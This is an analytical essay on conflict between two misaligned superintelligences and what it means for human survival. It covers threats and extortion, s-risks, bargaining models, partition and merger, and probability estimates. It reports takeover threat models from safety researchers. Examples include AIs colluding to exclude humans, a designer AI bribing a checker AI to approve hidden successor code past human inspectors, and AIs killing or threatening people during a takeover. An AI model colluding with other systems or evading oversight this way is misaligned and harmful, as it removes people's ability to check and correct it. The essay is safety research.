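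People who fight for one of the systems may believe that they are defending their country, but any country that hosts a system becomes a target for its rival. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Fortune that as armies come to rely on drones and robots, even local wars could spread across regions or the whole world, because each side will want to strike the distant command centers and data centers that control these machines.

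Finally, a system could threaten to harm people if its rival cares about them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an AI that has learned human preferences and controls valuable resources. Another AI might extort it by threatening to do whatever would violate those preferences most, such as killing people. Elara-3 is vulnerable to this in the 2026 scenario, but a rival that wanted only staples would give up nothing to save human lives, so taking hostages would not work against it. This danger to humans is greater if one of the two systems is partly aligned.

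### Executed threats

Some researchers worry most about threats that are carried out. They want to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists conflict between AI systems as one possible cause. If the systems fail to reach a compromise, they may do terrible harm as a tactic, even though none of them wants the harm for its own sake. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research agenda on the problem. Reducing conflict between powerful AI systems is still the main topic of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

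A threatener may have to carry out many threats for each one that succeeds. Suppose B can gain 0.1 of the prize if A gives in, and loses 0.01 if A refuses and B carries out the threat. If g is the chance that A gives in, the threat is worth

0.1g − 0.01(1 − g)

to B. This is positive whenever g is above about 9%, so B might make such threats even if A refused nine times out of ten. If carrying out the threat cost B 0.1 instead, g would have to be above 50%.

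How much a threatener would lose by carrying out its threat is crucial. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) gives damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties as examples. With only two superintelligences, these may not matter much.

Skeptics reply that wars end, and that neither side would start one it expected to last forever. They also doubt that a war between two misaligned systems would involve much suffering, because if neither system's goals have anything to do with conscious beings, neither can hurt the other by making such beings suffer. And once A has refused, B gains nothing by carrying out its threat, so it would do so only if it had bound itself beforehand or expected to make more threats later.

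The reply about goals is the strongest. A war that ends can still kill everyone on Earth, and commitments made too early could bind a system to a pointless threat. But to cause suffering on a cosmic scale, a threat would probably have to involve enormous numbers of conscious minds, perhaps simulated, and a target that cared what happened to them. Two systems that want paperclips and staples wouldn't care about those minds. DiGiovanni describes other ways AI could cause such suffering, including training that accidentally produces a malicious system and attempts at alignment that narrowly fail.

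Surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward something nobody really cares about, are one proposed protection. Baumann warns that they could backfire if they reduced what threateners stood to gain. Threateners might then punish a system for adopting a surrogate goal by targeting what it originally cared about.

### How a war could end

If one system wins, humans face a single misaligned superintelligence, though perhaps a damaged one. The winner of a quick, covert war would have lost almost nothing. After a year of fighting in which neither side could make chips, the winner might have less than a tenth of its original computing power, and people would have a short time to act before it recovered.

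The two sides could also fight for a while and then make a deal, because fighting reveals information that they had kept secret. In the earlier example, A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong, and makes a tough offer unless it thinks the chance that B is strong is above two thirds. Suppose A starts at 50%, B refuses the offer, and a strong B would have a 90% chance of surviving the first week of war, but a weak B would have a 30% chance. If B survives the week, A should raise its estimate to at least 75%. If the stakes haven't changed, A now prefers to make an offer that a strong B would accept.

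Exhaustion does less to solve a commitment problem. If A attacked because B was catching up, peace will last only if the war has stopped B's growth or the two have found a way to make promises binding. A deal between exhausted rivals might also exclude humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the central danger is that humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to several that compete and cooperate with each other.

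The most hopeful ending for humans is that the two systems destroy each other. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb about a snipe and a clam that fight until a fisherman catches them both. An AI might deal with its strongest rival before turning to humans, which would give people time to recover and quietly build strength. Wu adds that one system might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity if it thought extermination would help its rival more.

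Humans would regain control only if the war destroyed both systems, a working society survived, and people then prevented another AI from taking over. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that the first condition has a 20% chance of being met, and each of the other two has an even chance once the earlier ones are met. Humans would then end up in control after only 5% of wars. Their chances would be better if the systems fought mainly through software than if they used nuclear or biological weapons.

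AI can't run without electricity, and people lived without it for thousands of years, so humans could in theory stop both systems by switching off every computer at once. But today's cities could not last long in a blackout, and stored copies of the AIs would survive it. Someone could restart those copies when the power came back, or a developer could train a new system with the same flaws.

The two systems would also foresee this danger, which gives them another reason to settle. If they still expect to fight, each has a motive to act before the war starts so that humans can't exploit it, for example by taking control of human weapons or killing humans.

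## Whether humans fare better with two systems than with one

A second superintelligence could help humans by competing for their support, or by caring about them when the first does not. It could also get them killed in a war that a single superintelligence would have had no reason to fight.

### What humans could bring to the bargain

In the first days after takeoff, humans still own nearly all the chips, power stations and weapons. If A and B are evenly matched, even a weak ally matters. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of strength, humans have 10, and the odds of winning a war equal the ratio of strengths (m = 1). If humans join B, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. If they join A, it falls to about 45%. B can therefore gain up to nine percentage points if it offers humans a better deal than A does.

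Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans' influence to that of small states in a coalition. Even a system that does not care about people might offer them something in return for their help.

The value of that help would shrink quickly. If A and B double in strength every week and humans stay at 10 units, joining B raises its chance of winning by only 0.3 percentage points after four weeks and 0.005 after ten. Humans would also have little reason to trust promises of later rewards. Goldstein argues that humanity can't trust an AI to keep today's bargain if the AI expects to be much stronger tomorrow. Rewarding humans immediately doesn't solve this, because humans most want to stay alive, and a system would have to keep letting them live indefinitely.

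Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks the bargaining model doesn't apply to conflict between humans and much stronger systems, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Two superintelligences could still seriously harm each other, so any leverage humans had would come mostly from the rivalry between them.

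Even human-level AI systems would have less reason to spare civilians than a human enemy has. In wars between states, each side has some reason to spare the other's civilians, because it wants its own spared. An AI may have no civilians to protect. Goldstein adds that biological weapons may not work on AI systems. A could therefore kill everyone with a virus and leave B's machines intact, and B would object only if it needed people or cared about them.

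Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they have trouble coordinating against humans. The idea comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Two systems can coordinate much more easily than twenty, so this protection is weakest when there are only two.

### Why the systems might leave humans out

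In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He argues that the natural equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with people. Their deals would depend on reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably.

Yudkowsky expects attempts to play AI systems off against each other to fail for the same reason. Suppose people ask one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. Secretly, the checker wants paperclips and the designer wants staples. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. The checker can verify this commitment, so it approves them. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans. A superhuman checker can see that the new system would divide the universe between the two AIs, but the human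 inspectors can't.

Both versions assume that superintelligences can verify each other's promises. If they can't in the first weeks after takeoff, each has less of an advantage over humans as a partner for the other. Humans would still be in a weak position, because an AI could probably predict them fairly well while they couldn't check what it told them.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the systems could exclude humans even without reading each other's code, because powerful parties communicate faster and more precisely with each other than with weaker ones. The essay compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two know each other well enough to guess the same alibi, so the third, who tells a different story, looks guilty even though the other two meant no harm.

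The essay's main example is a tribe that meets two industrial nations that hate each other and both want its land. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers the offer seriously, but it meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe. In those meetings it hints at the offer to gain small advantages, and each hint makes the trap less likely to work. The enemy learns of the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations unite against the tribe.

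Two superintelligences could negotiate much faster than humans can respond. If they exchange one offer per second and humans need a day to answer, the systems can exchange 86,400 offers before humans reply.

The essay also points out that humans who haven't solved alignment couldn't tell whether a joint successor shared their values. Either system might be able to teach them how to tell, but then the two systems would have to share the universe with a third party. If humans wanted an equal part, each system's share would fall from a half to a third. That is a strong reason to exclude humans, though it is much weaker if they ask only to keep Earth.

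One reader proposed, as a safeguard, giving each copy of an AI only the data it needs for one task, then erasing its memory. Such a copy wouldn't know who sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and would have little time to plot. Developers might be able to do this before takeoff, but it does not help against two systems that already choose their own tasks.

### Did rivalry help colonized peoples?

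Another reader objected that the colonial story gets history wrong, because colonizing nations fought each other far more than they cooperated, and local peoples took sides. The choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot.

The essay's author asked a reader how often colonized peoples ended up better off, especially by playing rival powers against each other. The reader replied that they generally didn't, but that outcomes varied a great deal. On this account, rivalry between strong powers can affect how much a weaker people loses without allowing it to keep what it had. Humans might have even less bargaining power, because colonizers needed local guides, traders and workers for generations, while a superintelligence with good robots might need people for only a few months.

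### A coalition around humanity

The same reader thinks the essay overlooks the best argument for several systems. Partly aligned systems all care about people to some extent, so they could form a coalition around that concern, whereas misaligned systems with random goals have no more in common with each other than with humans. The misaligned systems might ally in response, but would probably turn on each other if they won.

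The reader compares this to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect, because the Allies won with the help of the Soviet Union, which did not share the others' commitment to democracy. But it suggests that a coalition around humanity might have to include a misaligned system and might break up after winning.

With only two systems, the coalition would consist of one system and its human supporters. The AI Futures Project lists advantages for both aligned and misaligned AIs. The truth helps an aligned AI when people investigate it, and people who trust it can give it their computing power. A misaligned AI can use any attack that is easier to carry out than to prevent, and it doesn't have to wait for permission or obey the law.

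Human support matters most while people still control most of the chips. In the group's 2026 scenario, this support lets the aligned system catch up with more capable rivals. If the misaligned system already had its own factories, the same support would help much less.

### The chance that at least one system is aligned

Such a coalition needs an aligned or partly aligned member, and two systems provide two chances of having one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, 20 independent systems have an 88% chance of including at least one aligned system.

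With two systems, there is a 1% chance that both are aligned, an 18% chance that exactly one is, and an 81% chance that neither is. Humans therefore have a 19% chance of getting at least one aligned system, compared with 10% if there is only one system.

Adding a second system doesn't increase humans' expected share of resources. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 1% chance that both are aligned and an 18% chance that only one is. If the two systems divide everything equally and an aligned system uses its share for humans, the expected share is 1% × 1 + 18% × 0.5 = 10%, the same as with one system. The second system raises the chance that humans get a share from 10% to 19%, but in most of those cases they get half instead of everything.

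Someone who mainly wants people to survive should prefer the 19%, while someone who values resources in proportion to their amount should be indifferent. Both attitudes appear in the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares, an AI safety researcher, cares mostly about making the future of the universe wonderful. A reader replied that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed.

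The 19% figure does not account for war. If a proportion w of the cases with at least one aligned system end in a war fatal to humans, humans' chance of survival is 0.19(1 − w), which falls to 10% when w is about 47%. If two aligned systems would never fight each other, the chance falls to 10% when war is fatal in 50% of the cases with exactly one aligned system.

More generally, if each system has a chance p of being aligned, a second one improves humans' chance of survival only if w is below

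(1 − p) / (2 − p).

This limit is 33% if p is 50% and 9% if p is 90%. The better developers are at alignment, the lower the chance of war that would cancel the benefit of a second system.

The calculation also assumes that the two systems' values are independent, but their developers may use similar training methods and make the same mistakes. If the systems are always both aligned or both misaligned, humans have the same 10% chance with two systems as with one, and any risk of war makes two systems worse than one.

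A race could also lower each system's odds of being aligned. The AI Futures Project expects close competition to push companies to spend more computing power on capabilities and less on safety. It also expects companies to release powerful models earlier to raise money, which would help by leading the public to demand more scrutiny. The table compares several possibilities with a single system that has a 10% chance of being aligned.

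| Two systems | Chance at least one is aligned | Expected human share without war | Rate of fatal war that cancels the survival benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% each, correlation of 0.5 | 14.5% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% each, fully correlated | 10% | 10% | No benefit |
| 7% each because of a race, independent | 13.5% | 7% | 26% |
| 5% each because of a race, independent | 9.8% | 5% | No benefit |

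These figures hold only if an aligned laggard is enough to save humanity. If the leader can defeat the laggard easily, only the leader's values matter, and the chance returns to 10% or less.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor several systems, but accept that gambling once on a single system could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough. Millidge argues that a world with a single winner requires perfect alignment on the first attempt. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that people often see a single system as safer, partly because many powerful systems could spread dangerous biotechnology. Both the benefits of variety and the dangers of wide access would be smaller with two systems than with many.

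### What it would cost to spare Earth

Even if neither system is aligned, humans might survive because one of them cares slightly about people. This argument depends on a superintelligence giving up little by leaving Earth alone.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts Earth's share of the sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. A system that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it but won't pay without a reason. In the same way, a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans would take Earth's share of the light too.

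Trade would not necessarily give either system a reason to keep humans alive. By the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's work is worth more than the land and energy it uses. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take humans apart once it can use their atoms to build better trading partners.

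Soares adds that an indifferent AI can take both the sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build another. A reader replied that the AI could watch people with several superintelligent guards each, which would use little energy compared with a person's own body, which runs on about 100 watts.

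In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference about humans would outweigh the gain. People would spend more than a trillionth of their income (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilization that created it, though it might also want that civilization gone. Christiano puts the overall chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%.

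Yudkowsky's essay also appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. A reader of that version found it obvious that indifferent superintelligences wouldn't spare Earth, but wanted Yudkowsky to address Christiano's argument that superintelligences might not be entirely indifferent. The reader noted that Carl Shulman agrees with Christiano almost completely.

With two systems, a slight preference for human survival is more likely to affect the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of misaligned systems slightly want humans to live, 10% slightly want them dead, and 60% are indifferent and would kill them for resources. With one such system, humans survive 30% of the time.

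With two systems, one that cares about humans can give an indifferent one something in exchange for leaving Earth alone. Both systems care in 9% of cases, one cares and the other is indifferent in 36%, and one cares and the other is hostile in 6%. If the caring system has the stronger preference in half of that last group, humans survive in 48% of cases. Under the same assumption, if c is the chance that a system cares and i the chance that it is indifferent, the chance of survival rises from c with one system to c(1 + i) with two.

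B could offer A a tiny share of the prize to spare Earth. If A would lose a billionth of the prize by sparing Earth and B values human survival at a millionth, any amount in between leaves both better off. Humans might even be able to bargain for their own survival. In the earlier example, their support after ten weeks was still worth 0.005 percentage points of the prize, about 50,000 times what A would lose by sparing Earth. A system that could bind itself to sparing Earth in return for that support would gain far more than it gave up.

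### How competition raises the price

Christiano nevertheless considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A single ruling system doesn't need to hurry. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay its development by about a month, which would make almost no difference to it in the long run. But in a race, being a few days faster can give one system a much larger share.

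Suppose two equally strong systems double in strength every week, and one delays its growth by two days to protect Earth's climate. If the odds of winning a war equal the ratio of the systems' strengths (m = 1), its chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%. A four-week delay would lower it to 6%. Even with the two-day delay, it loses about 5% of the prize in expectation, some 50 million times the billionth that a single ruler would give up by sparing Earth. A system that values human survival at a millionth of the prize would therefore spare Earth if it ruled alone, but not in this race.

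If both systems slowed down by the same amount, neither would fall behind the other. They would need a way to check each other's industry and make the agreement binding, as they would for any other arms-control deal. The technology that lets them avoid war could therefore also let them spare people while giving up little.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. That reasoning removes much of Christiano's concern when one AI is clearly ahead, but it doesn't apply to two systems too evenly matched for either to win quickly.

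### When slight regard is not enough

How much system A can gain by threatening humans depends on how much its rival, B, cares about them. If B values human survival at a millionth of what the two are competing for, A can't extort more than that. If B is fully aligned, A might be able to demand a large part of the universe. Even a small ransom may be worth demanding, though, if A loses almost nothing by making the threat.

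B may also find it hard to tell a fair trade from extortion. If A had planned to use Earth for factories, B would be compensating it for a real loss. But A might have had no use for Earth and invented the plan after learning that B cared. B could avoid this by hiding its concern for people, but A might then destroy Earth for a tiny gain, even though B would gladly have compensated it for leaving Earth alone. As with hidden strength, concealment could prevent a deal that both sides would prefer.

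Christiano points out that AI systems might also threaten people directly. A fairly weak system could use threats to try to make governments back down during a takeover, and might kill many people by carrying them out. A rival would make this more likely if it left the system no time to take over gradually.

A misaligned AI might also care about humans in a way they wouldn't want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that such an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation of them. People trying to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to remove wild animals' suffering or to suit their own tastes. Another reader argued that a weak AI that cared about some feature of humans might keep people alive and well, but that a superintelligence could find better ways to produce that feature without them.

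Suppose only half of the caring systems in the earlier example would protect living people as they are, and the rest would sell Earth as readily as an indifferent system would. The chance of human survival then falls from 30% to 15% with one system in control, and from 48% to 26% with two systems that can trade. A second system still improves the odds, but in most cases humans don't survive either way.

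### Partition, merger and war against a single ruler

How much of this benefit humans would get depends on how the two systems settle their rivalry. The table again uses the original assumptions, under which 30% of misaligned systems slightly want humans to live.

| Outcome | Chance that humans survive |
|---|---|
| One misaligned ruler | 30% |
| Partition or merger with binding terms that reflect both sides' regard | 48% |
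| Partition that gives Earth to either side at random, without terms | 30% |
| Merger by lottery, without terms | 30% |
| War | 17% |

In a partition, whichever system gets Earth is in effect humanity's only ruler. Partition doesn't protect people if both systems are indifferent to them, but it helps if one system cares about people and can trade for Earth or get its rival to promise to leave the planet alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison with small states fits partition best, because both powers survive and may still want allies. Yudkowsky objects that humans can't take part in the deals that would protect them.

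The 50/25/25 deal in the AI Futures Project's scenario avoids this objection only because one of the three systems is aligned and negotiates for people. Humans do far better than they would under either misaligned system alone, but they permanently lose three quarters of what a single aligned ruler could have given them. A partition can also leave the two systems in an arms race, in which sparing Earth still means giving up valuable resources.

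A merger ends the race between the two systems, so sparing Earth again means giving up only a billionth or less of the resources at stake. The merged system might spare Earth even if only one of the original systems cared slightly about humans. Suppose it gives system A's goal a weight of 0.6 and system B's a weight of 0.4, and only B cares about humans. If Earth is a billionth of the resources and would otherwise be used for A's goal, the merged system spares it as long as B values human survival more than 1.5 billionths as much as it values all the resources.

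But the designers would have to copy that concern correctly. Gatlen doubts that a system could quickly transfer its values with even 99% accuracy, and a preference worth a millionth of the prize would be easy to lose. If the systems choose the successor by lottery instead, only the winner's concern for humans matters, unless both have agreed that the winner must spare Earth.

*A Common-Sense Case* predicts that misaligned systems will get rid of humanity and then divide the gains through a joint successor. Whether they would need to do this first depends on how much trouble humans could cause and whether either system wanted to keep them. Once the systems merge, humans have no second power to turn to, so any protection has to be part of the successor's goals from the start.

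War is usually the worst of the three outcomes for humans. The table is based on the assumptions that one side wins 80% of wars, that half of those wars kill everyone, and that the winner spares any surviving humans 30% of the time, the same rate as for any single ruler. Humans therefore have a 12% chance of being spared by a winner. Adding the estimated 5% of wars in which both systems are destroyed and humans regain control brings the total to 17%.

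On these numbers, two systems that can make binding terms for Earth are safer for humans than one if their chance of going to war is below about 58%. If they can't make such terms, humans have the same 30% chance under peace as under a single ruler, and any risk of war makes two systems worse than one.

If Yudkowsky is right that no misaligned system would care about people at all, rule by one system, a partition and a merger would all be fatal. Only war would offer any hope, because the two systems might destroy each other. A second system would therefore slightly improve humanity's chances.

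A second system looks more dangerous on Christiano's view. If 70% of misaligned systems care slightly about humans and 20% are indifferent, people have a 70% chance under a single ruler and an 84% chance under two rulers that reach a binding deal. With the other assumptions unchanged, their chance after a war is 33%, so a second system helps only if the chance of war is below about 27%.
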